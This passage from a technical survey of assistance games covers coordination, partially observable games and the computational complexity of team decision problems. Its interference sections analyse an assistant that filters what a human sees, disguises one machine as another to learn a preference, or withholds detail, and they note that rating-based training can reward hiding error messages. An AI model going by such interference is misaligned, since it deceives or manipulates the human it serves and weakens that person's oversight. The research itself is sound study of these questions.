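Mahajan and Mannan give an example with two devices that share a communication channel. Each device can detect whether it has a packet to send, but not whether the other does. A transmission succeeds only if the channel is free and the other device stays silent. The coordinator prescribes that each device either send if it has a packet or stay silent, which gives four possible pairs of prescriptions at each step. In one case they solve, both devices stay silent for one step after finding the channel busy. Otherwise, only the device more likely to have a packet may send. The common information does not reveal which device has a packet, so sometimes the chosen device has nothing to send.

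### Solving the A-or-B game backward

In the A-or-B game, let b be the probability that the human wants B. After the human acts, the assistant has no private information, so its prescription is just the item to deliver. If b is updated on the human's action, the more likely item is the right one with probability max(b, 1 − b), which is the value of the last step.

At the first step, the coordinator chooses among four prescriptions for the human.

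| Prescription for the human | Expected reward | At b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | max(b, 1 − b) | 0.5 |
| 1 for A, 2 for B | 1 − 0.2b | **0.9** |
| 2 for A, 1 for B | 0.8 + 0.2b | **0.9** |
| Always 2 | max(b, 1 − b) − 0.2 | 0.3 |

Under the second prescription, action 2 raises b to 1 and the assistant delivers B. The program cannot get stuck at 0.5, because it evaluates every prescription together with the assistant's best response to the resulting belief.

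### Two older approaches

The person-by-person approach can find person-by-person optima, and it can also show that a party never needs some piece of information, provided this is true whatever the other party does. Nayyar and colleagues explain why it cannot show that the coordinator's belief is enough. Suppose the assistant's policy depends on the exact order of past events. The human then needs to remember that order to predict the assistant, even if it reveals nothing about the world. Each can safely ignore the order only if the other does too.

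The designer plans for both parties together, entirely in advance. At each step, the designer chooses complete rules that cover every possible common history. The coordinator sees which history has occurred and chooses prescriptions only for that one. In the weather example, the designer compares 256 pairs, while the coordinator compares 16 on any day. This advantage disappears if the parties share no information. If they share everything, the prescriptions become ordinary actions, and the problem is the same as planning for one decision-maker.

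The method requires that common information is never lost. If the parties lost some of it, the coordinator could no longer calculate its next belief from its current one. Separately, if private information keeps growing, each prescription has to cover more and more cases. Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2021), in *Decentralized Control of Two Agents with Nested Accessible Information*, address this second problem for two agents when one can see part of the other's memory. They first use the person-by-person approach to replace the first agent's growing memory with a belief, and then apply prescriptions. A standard assistance game avoids the problem because the human's only private information is θ, which never changes.

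### Assistance games with many steps

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by the following elements:

- S, the set of world states, which both parties can see.
- A_H and A_R, the actions available to the human and to the assistant.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the next state is s′ after the two actions in state s.
- Θ, the set of possible goals, one of which is the true goal θ.
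- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both parties receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the starting probabilities, which both parties know.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

The game starts with a random state and goal, and only the human sees the goal. At each step, both parties see the state, act at the same time, receive the reward and see what the other did. They aim to maximize the expected sum of γᵗ times the reward at step t. Turn-taking games, such as the A-or-B game, also fit this definition if a party's action has no effect when it is the other's turn.

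Because the human's goal θ is the only private information, the coordinator gives the human a prescription δ that maps each goal to an action, and it gives the assistant a single action. The hidden state consists of the world state s and θ, so it has |S| × |Θ| possible values however long the game lasts. With 100 world states and 10 goals, that is 1,000 values. An assistance game is a special case of a Dec-POMDP, a problem in which several decision-makers share a reward but observe different things. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include everything each party has privately observed. A party that privately sees one of three things at each step has 3^10 = 59,049 possible histories after ten steps.

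The coordinator can see s, so it is uncertain only about θ, and its belief b about θ is the same as the assistant's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's action depends only on the current state and this belief, while the human's action can also depend on θ. To update the belief after the human acts, the assistant rules out every goal for which δ prescribes a different action, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

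The dynamic program becomes

V_t(s, b) = max over δ and a_R of Σ_θ b(θ) [ R(s, δ(θ), a_R; θ) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, δ(θ), a_R) V_{t+1}(s′, b′) ],

where b′ is the belief after the assistant sees the action δ(θ).

The hidden state is now small, but the coordinator has many choices at every step. It chooses a human action for each goal and one assistant action, which gives |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| combinations. With 3 human actions, 10 goals and 4 assistant actions, that is 3¹⁰ × 4 = 236,196. With 20 goals, it is about 14 billion.

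### Computing the human's reply inside the update

Malik and colleagues cut the 236,196 choices to 4, one for each assistant action. They start with the assistant's conditional plans. In the cooking game, one such plan is to prepare meat now and then copy the human if the human prepares bread or tomatoes. A plan σ consists of a first action a_R and a follow-up plan v(a) for each action a the human might take.

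Standard POMDP algorithms calculate the value α_σ(s, θ) of following plan σ for every state and goal. They do this with a Bellman update, which adds the current reward to the discounted value of what follows. In the version Malik and colleagues use, the reward depends only on the state and the goal, and their modified update is

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max over a of Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a, a_R) α_{v(a)}(s′, θ).

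The new part is the maximum over the human's action a. The human knows θ and sees the state. If the human also knows the assistant's plan, they can work out the result of each action and choose the best one. The planner can do the same calculation for every possible goal, so it does not need to search over prescriptions.

To see why this loses nothing, let Q(θ, a) be the value of action a to a human with goal θ when the assistant's plan is fixed. Then

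max over δ of Σ_θ b(θ) Q(θ, δ(θ)) = Σ_θ b(θ) max over a of Q(θ, a).

The left side searches over whole prescriptions, while the right side chooses the best action for each goal separately. With 3 actions and 10 goals, the planner examines 30 combinations of goal and action instead of 59,049 prescriptions. The two sides are equal because, under a fixed plan, the assistant responds to each action in the same way regardless of what the human would have done with a different goal. In the coordinator's original program, however, the assistant's response depends on its belief, which depends on which other goals would have led to the same action.

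This procedure avoids the trap that comes with improving one policy at a time, because the planner finds the human's best reply to every candidate plan before choosing one. In the A-or-B game, the assistant has four plans. With the human's best replies, the two that ignore the human's action are each worth 0.5 and the two that use a code are each worth 0.9, so the planner chooses a code.

The update requires the human to be fully informed. If the assistant had private information that affected its plan, the human would not know how the assistant would respond and would have to average over the possibilities, using a belief based on past events. Taking a separate maximum for each state and goal would then assume knowledge that the human doesn't have.

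The assistant has few actions, but the number of possible plans still grows quickly with their length. With 4 assistant actions and 3 human actions, there are 4 one-step plans, 4 × 4³ = 256 two-step plans, and 4 × 256³, or about 67 million, three-step plans. Algorithms discard plans that are never best for any belief, but this may not be enough. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that, despite the exponential saving, planning over beliefs is still intractable for an assistant that has to plan while it works.

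### Humans who make mistakes

The original reduction gives the assistant an optimal policy only if the human always chooses the best action. Malik and colleagues relax this requirement by replacing the maximum in their update with an average over the human's possible actions, weighted by how likely the human is to choose each one. These probabilities may depend on the values of the actions in any way. A common choice is to make them proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

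In the A-or-B game, suppose the assistant takes action 1 to mean that the human wants A and action 2 to mean that the human wants B. A human who wants A gets 1 from action 1 and −0.2 from action 2. A human who wants B gets 0 from action 1 and 0.8 from action 2. With β = 5, the human sends the right signal at least 98% of the time, and the plan is worth about 0.89. With β = 1, the human often sends the wrong signal, and the plan is worth about 0.64.

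This human still takes the assistant's future responses into account, so the model allows for both perfect and imperfect teaching. However, the assistant's plan is now best for a particular model of human error, and may not be best for a real person if that model is wrong.

Malik and colleagues simulated several combinations of human and assistant in a cooking game with four recipes and three ingredients. When the human chose actions with the assistant's learning in mind, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time on average, even if the human made mistakes. When the human ignored the assistant's learning, the average was about 70% without mistakes and 41% with them. The assistant's assumptions about the human mattered less. Three of the four assistants averaged about 76%, and the fourth, which expected the human to make mistakes and ignore its learning, averaged 66%.

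### How much faster is it?

Malik and colleagues first compared exact solvers on cooking games with two ingredients. The table gives the time each solver took to find the robot's best policy.

| Number of recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
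| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster. Adding a third ingredient made the problem harder for both solvers. The standard one had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

The modified update also improved two approximate solvers. Point-based value iteration saves time by calculating values only at a sample of beliefs. After an hour on a game with five ingredients, the standard version found a policy with a value of 0, while the modified version reached the highest possible value, 0.9025. The other solver, POMCP, simulates possible futures at random. With four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the modification raised its average value from 0.429 to 0.631, although both figures had wide margins of error.

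In a second test, a human and a Mars rover took turns steering the rover to rocks whose scientific value only the human knew. The standard solvers ran out of memory once the rover could move more than one square per turn. The modified solver found the best policy within two hours when each party could move two squares.

### Games too large for exact planning

An assistant can avoid planning for both parties if it starts with a fixed model of the human. The game is then a POMDP for the assistant alone. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in a Minecraft game where an assistant helps build a house without seeing the design. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. A neural network predicts the design and the human's next actions, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

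When Laidlaw and colleagues paired this assistant with a simulated human trained to imitate real players, the assistant built about 27% of the house. The simulated human placed or broke 158 blocks on average, compared with 200 when building alone. This approach handles far larger games than exact planning, but it searches only for a good reply to the human model. Unlike the coordinator, it therefore cannot find a better code that would require the human to behave differently.

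Other games are easy because the human's first action can reveal the goal without losing reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac test for this as part of their one-round procedure. A game passes if no action is the human's best signal for two different goals, and if every best signal still lets the pair earn as much as they would if the assistant already knew the goal. The assistant then learns the goal in one step, which leaves an ordinary planning problem.

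This test takes time proportional to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|. But a game with ten goals and three human actions always fails it, because there are too few actions for each goal to have its own.

### A plan both parties must share

The common-information method finds a plan but does not ensure that the human and the assistant agree on it. The assistant can update its belief correctly only if it knows which prescription the human is following, so a tie between two plans remains a problem, as in the A-or-B game.

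Even when there is no tie, the parties need to start with the same probabilities. Suppose the human thinks B has a 45% chance of being drawn as the want, while the assistant thinks it has a 55% chance. Each solves the A-or-B game correctly and finds a single best plan, which is to use action 2 for the less likely want. The human therefore uses action 2 to mean B, but the assistant reads it as A and gets every delivery wrong.

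## When the assistant also has private information

In the assistance games so far, the human has known everything the assistant knows. Real assistants often have information their users lack, such as details they saw while reading a program's code or searching the web.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has code for the job, and only the assistant can tell whether it is legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the shared reward for running the code. Not running it earns 0.

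| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The assistant can run the code, drop the task or ask for permission. If it always asks, the human should agree only if the version is 2.0, and the pair earns 1 on average. In the best joint policy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. A human who knows this rule can infer from a request that the code is modern, so the assistant's actions also act as signals.

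### Partially observable assistance games

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study the general case. A partially observable assistance game (POAG) has two elements that the original assistance game lacks:

- Ω_H and Ω_A, the sets of things that the human and the assistant can observe.
- O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A), the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and the two actions.

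Only the human knows θ, as before, but either party may now be unable to see the world state or the other's action, so each has to act on its own history of observations and actions. The assistant's action can also affect what the human observes next, even if it changes nothing else. A POAG is a two-party Dec-POMDP, and finding its best pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, which is worse than NP-hard.

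In the original game, the coordinator was uncertain only about θ. In a POAG, the method of Nayyar and colleagues requires the coordinator to track a belief about the world state, θ and everything that each party has privately observed and still remembers. If each party privately sees one of three things at every step, the 1,000 hidden possibilities in the earlier example grow to about 3.5 trillion after ten steps. The coordinator must also give the assistant a prescription that covers every private history rather than a single action, and Malik and colleagues' shortcut no longer applies.

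The coordinator's belief stays small if each party has a single private fact that never changes. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyzes such a game, in which the coordinator needs only the joint probabilities of the human's preferences and the quality of the assistant's proposal.

### Two definitions of interference

An assistant that can affect what the human sees might show the human less than it could. To define this, Emmons and colleagues first call one observation at most as informative as another if someone could generate the first from the second without knowing the state, by adding noise or dropping detail. For example, a temperature rounded to the nearest ten degrees is less informative than the exact reading, because anyone with the exact reading can round it.

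An action interferes with observations if the assistant has another action that affects the state and the immediate reward in the same way but always gives the human a more informative observation. Because both actions must have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward, the definition excludes cases where the assistant has to choose between informing the human and getting something done.

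This definition applies to each action in isolation. But a human who knows the assistant's policy can also learn from which action the assistant chooses. A policy therefore interferes with observations if, at some step, the assistant could use a different rule for choosing actions that has the same effect on the state and the reward but gives a human who knows which rule it is following a more informative observation.

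An action can be interference under either definition without being interference under the other. Suppose the assistant knows that a door is locked, and the human would learn this by watching it try the handle. If the assistant stands still instead, that is interference by policy, even though it hasn't hidden anything from view. The list of software versions below is an example of the opposite case.

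Interference under either definition leaves the human less certain than they could have been, but it does not deceive them. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still assign correct probabilities to the possible states.

### Filtering a list

In the first example, a human wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's chips. The human sees which versions are available, and the assistant sees which are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant can't speak, but it can remove versions from the list before the human sees it. The human then picks a version, and the pair earns 1 if that version is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

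The assistant should remove every incompatible version. The human can then pick anything left and always earn 1. In the formal example, every combination with at least one suitable version is equally likely. If the assistant removed nothing, a human choosing from the list would succeed only about 53% of the time.

Each removal, taken as a single action, interferes with observations, because someone with the full list could delete an entry without knowing anything about compatibility. The policy as a whole does not interfere, because a human who knows the rule can tell from the filtered list which versions are suitable, which nobody could work out from the full list.

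The pair also doesn't have to agree on a code, because here, unlike in the A-or-B game, the signal's meaning follows from the task. A human who takes the list at face value, unaware that the assistant has changed it, still installs a suitable version.

### When hiding is unnecessary

The assistant has a reason to filter the list only because it knows something the human doesn't. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions.

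Suppose an assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. It can first turn on logging, which lets both it and the human see whether the installation worked. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without the log, running the experiment would earn −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and the pair earns 0. With the log, the human runs it only after a success, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns on logging, even though this reveals its failures. By contrast, earlier research found that training an assistant on human ratings can reward it for hiding error messages.

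The proof starts with any optimal policy pair in which the assistant sometimes interferes, and replaces each interfering action with its more informative counterpart. The human now sees more, but can blur each new observation as the assistant would have and then act as before, so the pair earns the same reward.

The human can do this only if they know when the assistant would have interfered. They know this if they can see everything the assistant sees. In the list example, they can't do it because they don't know which versions the assistant would have removed.

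At the level of policies, there is always an optimal pair without interference, whatever the assistant knows. The argument is similar, except that an assistant may have infinitely many policies, so replacing one with a more informative one could go on forever. Emmons and colleagues avoid this by choosing, among the optimal policies at each step, one that leaves the human with the least average uncertainty about the state. No other policy with the same effects can be more informative than that one.

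### The value of information in a team

A single decision-maker never does worse by learning more before acting, because they can ignore what they learn. The same is true of a team's best joint policy, since a planner can write rules that ignore an extra observation. This reasoning fails when people have different interests. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) points out that extra information can change the equilibria of a game and leave a player worse off.

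The list example doesn't break the rule, even though the pair does better when the human sees fewer entries. The filtered list combines the human's information with the assistant's, so it is not a less detailed version of what the human would otherwise know.

Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, studied when one information structure is better than another for players who want the same thing. Garber and colleagues apply this result to games like the file-deletion one. One structure is at least as good as another in every such game exactly when the second can be produced from the first by adding noise to each party's observation separately. The noise may depend on a shared random draw, but the noise in one party's observation can't depend on what the other party observed. Otherwise it could reveal the assistant's observation to the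 human, and the pair might then do better under the second structure than under the first.

The rule applies only to the best joint policy. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who judges each proposal without considering what the assistant's request reveals. They prove that giving this human more information can reduce the reward, even if the assistant responds as well as it can.

A variation on the file-deletion game shows how. There are now three versions of the operating system and two types of code, and all six combinations are equally likely.

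| Operating system | Code X | Code Y |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 2 | 0 |
| Version 1.1 | 2 | −3 |
| Version 2.0 | −6 | −2 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of the version number. Running the code on version 1 earns 0.25 on average, so the human agrees to run it on version 1 and refuses on version 2. The assistant asks about code X and drops code Y, and the pair earns 0.67.

If the human can see the full version number, they start to refuse on version 1.1, where the average is −0.5. The assistant still does best by asking about code X, but the pair now earns only 0.33. If the human realized that the assistant never asks about code Y, they would agree on version 1.1 and the pair would earn 0.67 again. The extra detail does harm because the human combines it with the wrong beliefs about the code.

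### Altering a choice to learn a preference

In the list example, the assistant interferes to tell the human something. An assistant can also interfere to learn something, as in the second example from Emmons and colleagues. A human picks one of two machines for a computing job, and the assistant later picks a machine for another job. The human strongly prefers one type of machine, built around either graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and slightly prefers one processor brand, either Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference. Getting the preferred brand in the first job is worth 1, and getting the preferred type in the second is worth 10.

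Suppose both machines on offer are CPU machines of different brands, and the human is equally likely to have each combination of preferences. If the human picks their favorite brand, they earn 1, but the assistant learns nothing about the type and has to guess, which earns 5 on average. The expected total is 1 + 5 = 6.

The assistant could instead make one of the two look like a GPU machine. The human then chooses by type, which reveals the preference that matters for the second job. They get their favorite brand only half the time, but the expected total rises to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

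The pair could also earn 10.5 with an accurate display. The human would pick the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs", regardless of brand. This is an optimal pair without interference, as the theorem guarantees. But it depends on a code the two would have to share in advance, and the human would have to ignore the difference between the machines in front of them. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They prove that in some games every optimal pair has either a human who gives up immediate reward to send a signal or an assistant that interferes in both its actions and its policy. This holds even if the assistant has no private information, and even if it can send the human any message, because the human holds the missing information.

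Emmons and colleagues accept that asking the human directly would be simpler for a single decision, but they have in mind an assistant that makes many decisions and would annoy the human by asking about each one.

### Giving a noisy decision-maker less detail

The third incentive comes from human error and can arise even when neither party has private information. A human has to run a command with one of two options. The better option is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. The assistant can show the full manual page, which reveals which option is better and by how much, or a short summary, which reveals only which is better. With the summary, the better option is worth 4 on average.

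The human follows the exp(βQ) rule from the previous section, in which a higher β means fewer mistakes. With two options worth v and 0, the human picks the better one with probability

exp(βv) / (exp(βv) + 1).

At β = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. With the summary, v is 4. The human chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and earns 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93.
2. With the full page and a difference of 7, the human chooses correctly 99.9% of the time and earns about 6.99.
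3. With the full page and a difference of 1, the human chooses correctly only 73.1% of the time and earns about 0.73.
4. The average of the last two is about 3.86, so the summary is better.

The full page makes the human slightly more careful when a lot is at stake and much more careless when little is. Emmons and colleagues describe the full page as more complicated and easier to misread, but the formula leaves this out because its errors depend only on how far apart the options seem.

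The advantage also depends on how noisy the human is.

| β | Full page | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 5 | 3.997 | 4.000 |

Below a β of about 0.77, the full page is better. A very noisy human often makes mistakes even when 7 is at stake, and knowing the stakes helps them most in that case. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that extra information never hurts if β is small enough, but that if β is large enough, the assistant should withhold details that affect only how much better the best option is. The gain from withholding them shrinks as the human becomes more reliable and is negligible by β = 5.

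This is consistent with the theorem about assistants without private information, which assumes that the human responds optimally. A human who could ignore the size of the difference would do just as well with the full page.

### Choosing among five products

An assistant that hides something to convey its own information may also destroy some of the human's information. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game with five products. Each product has two qualities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses among the rest, usually but not always favoring those with a higher first quality.

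The assistant's best choice is to hide the products with the lowest second quality, treating any second quality it can't see as 0.5. Each setting was simulated with 30,000 trials. In the first settings, the assistant saw two second qualities, and β ranged from 0.01 to 100. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products and so making the choice itself. With a more reliable human, hiding a few products could still help, but hiding too many left the human's knowledge unused.

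They then varied how many second qualities the assistant could see. When it saw none, each additional hidden product lowered the reward, as the theorem would suggest. The more it saw, the more products were worth hiding, up to a point.

The averages are easy to calculate exactly for a human who always picks the highest first quality on view.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no second qualities | Assistant sees all five |
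|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | **1.42** |
| 3 | 1.17 | **1.42** |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Even a fully informed assistant should leave this human two or three products to choose from. The assistant in the experiment could not change how many products it left based on what it saw, for example by hiding more when several were clearly poor. The experiment also involved no real people.

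### Speaking instead of hiding

In the list example, the assistant could tell the human which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has a free channel to the human, large enough for everything it observes, some optimal pair involves no interfering actions. If the human has such a channel too, some optimal pair requires neither interference by the assistant nor the human choosing a worse option as a signal. In the machine example, the human would state a preference instead.

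But they doubt that these theorems settle the matter in practice. They expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text, because the human must spend time and effort on messages, and the two parties will sometimes misunderstand each other.

Both problems appear in an example from Tong. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. There is a 0.3 probability that the shelf is about to collapse, and only the robot can tell whether it is. For a cautious operator, the grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. Any other operator would want the robot to go ahead whether or not the shelf is sound. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the operator being cautious. It can ask before acting, but asking lowers the payoff by 100.

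If a cautious operator learns nothing about the shelf from a request, they expect 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from the grab and allow it. Asking would then reduce the reward by 100 without changing the operator's decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and an unsafe shelf falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe, a cautious operator stops the grab when asked. This improves the average reward by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

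As in the A-or-B game, neither party can make this improvement alone. Tong shows that repetition can help. The operator may come to distrust the robot's proposals after enough accidents, or the robot may keep asking, despite the loss, until the operator acts on its requests. In Tong's model the second route takes only one round, because the operator already knows that the robot asks only when there is danger and acts on this knowledge one round late.

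## The computational cost of finding the best pair of policies

When both parties have private information, the coordinator in the common-information method may have to track trillions of possibilities after ten steps. That makes the method slow, but it doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because someone might find a faster method. Complexity theorists instead compare problems, showing that a fast algorithm for one would also give fast algorithms for a whole class of others, including many for which nobody has found one.

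### Four classes of problems

The standard complexity classes contain yes-or-no questions, so the question for a team is whether any pair of policies has an expected reward of at least a given number K. Finding the best pair is at least as hard as answering this question. An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

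- P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, and the proof itself may be exponentially long.

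Each class includes the ones listed before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be quickly translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

| Problem | Complexity | Does a polynomial-time algorithm exist? |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker who always sees the state | In P | Yes |
| Two parties, one round, discrete actions | NP-complete | Only if P = NP |
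| One decision-maker who sees part of the state (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete | Only if P = PSPACE |
| Two parties who see different things over many steps (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete | No |

The problems with many steps have a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states.

Only the last row rules out a fast algorithm without relying on an unproved assumption, because mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ too, but nobody has proved it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow (2026) considers a proof far out of reach for both people and AI. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but these don't settle whether P and NP differ.

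All these results concern the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every game of a given type as the games get larger, but a particular game may be easy, as the A-or-B game is. Fortnow points out that even if P and NP differ, programs may work well on the problems people care about. It could also be that P equals NP but the algorithms for NP-complete problems are too slow to use.

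### Coloring a map together

A team problem can be NP-hard even if it lasts only one round. Suppose a human and an assistant each see a randomly chosen country on the same map, and neither knows which country the other sees. Each names one of three colors. They lose a point if they name different colors for the same country or the same color for neighboring countries.

Each party's policy is a list that gives every country a color. The pair never loses a point if the two lists are identical and no neighboring countries share a color. Such lists exist only if three colors are enough for the map, and deciding whether they are is NP-complete. A fast method for finding the best pair of policies would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether three colors are enough.

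A planner who could see both countries could easily choose two suitable colors afresh each time. The human, however, has to settle on one color for France that works whichever country the assistant sees. That choice limits the colors for Spain, which limits the colors for Portugal, and so on across the map.

This game is a discrete static team problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) note in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* that such problems are NP-complete even when each party has only three actions and every cost is 0 or 1.

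Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis then asked whether continuous problems are easier. Suppose each party observes a number between 0 and 1 and chooses another, and the cost never changes by more than the largest change in these four numbers. A planner can round the numbers to a fine grid and solve the resulting discrete problem. With one controller, this usually takes time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the error the planner will accept. They proved that for teams, an algorithm can meet one such time limit for all these costs if and only if P = NP. If P and NP differ, there is even a single cost function for which no polynomial-time algorithm works. This is consistent with Radner's theorem, because these costs don't have to be convex.

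### Witsenhausen's problem in whole numbers

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete. In this version, the starting state, the noise and both controllers' moves are whole numbers, and the input lists the probability of each starting state and noise value. The problem is to decide whether some pair of policies keeps the expected cost within a given limit.

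The proof starts from a puzzle with m elements and n groups of three elements each. The solver has to sort the groups into three classes so that groups in the same class never overlap and the first class covers every element. This puzzle is NP-complete, and it becomes a control problem as follows:

1. Each group becomes three possible starting states, one for each of its elements.
2. The penalty for a wrong estimate is so high that the second controller can never afford one. Two different starting states must therefore never produce the same observation.
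3. The noise values create two kinds of possible confusion. The first controller can avoid them only by moving all three states of a group by the same amount, and by moving states that represent the same element in different groups by different amounts.
4. At most one state per element can stay where it is, so at least 3n − m states have to move. The budget covers exactly that many moves of size 1.

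Every state therefore moves by 0, +1 or −1, and these three moves correspond to the three classes of the puzzle. The first controller can stay within the budget only by solving the puzzle.

Ho and Chang had tried several natural approaches to the discrete problem without success, and the theorem explains why. The theorem doesn't cover the original problem with Gaussian noise, because its proof relies on noise values spaced to create particular confusions, and Gaussian noise lacks that structure. Numerical searches have already found very good policies for the Gaussian problem at the benchmark values.

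### Many steps

In a game with many steps, a policy specifies an action for every history of observations. The earlier example has 59,049 histories after ten steps, so a party with two possible actions has 2^59,049 possible rules for the next step alone. That number has more than 17,000 digits.

A lone decision-maker can have just as many histories, but the best action after one history doesn't depend on the choice made after another. A planner can therefore work through them one at a time and reuse the same memory, which is why solving a POMDP is in PSPACE. A team's planner can't do this, because the value of one party's action depends on the other's whole policy.

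Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this makes Dec-POMDPs NEXP-complete. Their proof uses a game similar to map coloring, played on a square board. The game has several types of tile, a fixed type for one corner, and rules about which types may sit side by side or one above the other.

The environment picks two squares of the board at random, and each party learns the position of one of them, one binary digit at a time. Each then names a tile type. The reward is 0 if the two answers could belong to the same correctly tiled board, and −1 otherwise. The pair can guarantee a reward of 0 only if a correct tiling of the whole board exists.

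On a board with 2^20 squares along each side, the parties need only 80 steps to learn the two positions. The description of the game also stays short, because its state records how the two positions are related, but not the positions themselves. But a perfect policy has to assign tiles to about a trillion squares. Deciding whether a correct tiling exists is NEXP-complete, so deciding whether a perfect pair of policies exists is NEXP-hard.

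In a longer version of the same paper, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that the problem remains NEXP-complete when the two parties' observations together always reveal the full state. If the parties pooled their observations at every step, they would act as one decision-maker who sees everything, and the problem would be in P. A human and an assistant who together see the full state can therefore still face a very hard problem, because neither knows what the other has seen.

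Even if P equaled NP, Dec-POMDPs would have no polynomial-time algorithm. They may even need more than exponential time in the worst case, which is true if NEXP is larger than EXP, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply EXP = NEXP.

Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that finding even a nearly optimal pair is also NEXP-hard in general. If the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable under several standard ways of scoring long-run reward, so no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. This is true even for a single decision-maker.

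Garrido-Merchán attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the parties' lack of a shared belief. A channel that made every observation public would restore that belief, but the option to communicate is not enough. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) studied several classes of these problems in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* and found that adding communication didn't change the worst-case complexity of any of them. A planner who lets the parties exchange messages also has to decide what they should send and when.

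Restricting the task helps more. If each party affects and observes only its own part of the world, and only the shared reward links them, the complexity falls from NEXP to NP. Goldman and Zilberstein also give polynomial-time algorithms for some useful classes of problems in which the parties must reach a goal.

An assistance game is easier to solve when only the human has private information. The coordinator's prescription then lists just one human action per goal, so a planner can search the game using polynomial memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE.

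### Six tools and two signals

In a one-round assistance game, a pair of policies is a short list whose expected reward is easy to calculate, so deciding whether some pair earns at least K is in NP. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best expected reward is NP-hard here too, even when every reward is 0 or 1 and the human's action serves only as a signal.

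Suppose a human needs one of six tools, all equally likely, and the assistant can bring one of three boxes. The first box holds tools 1, 2 and 3, the second holds 4, 5 and 6, and the third holds 2, 3, 4 and 5. The human can communicate only by knocking once or twice on the wall. The pair earns 1 if the assistant brings a box with the right tool and 0 otherwise.

The assistant's policy chooses one box for each signal, so it can use at most two of the three boxes. The human then gives the signal for a box that holds the tool, if there is one. The expected reward is the number of tools in the two boxes, divided by six.

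| Boxes in use | Tools covered | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
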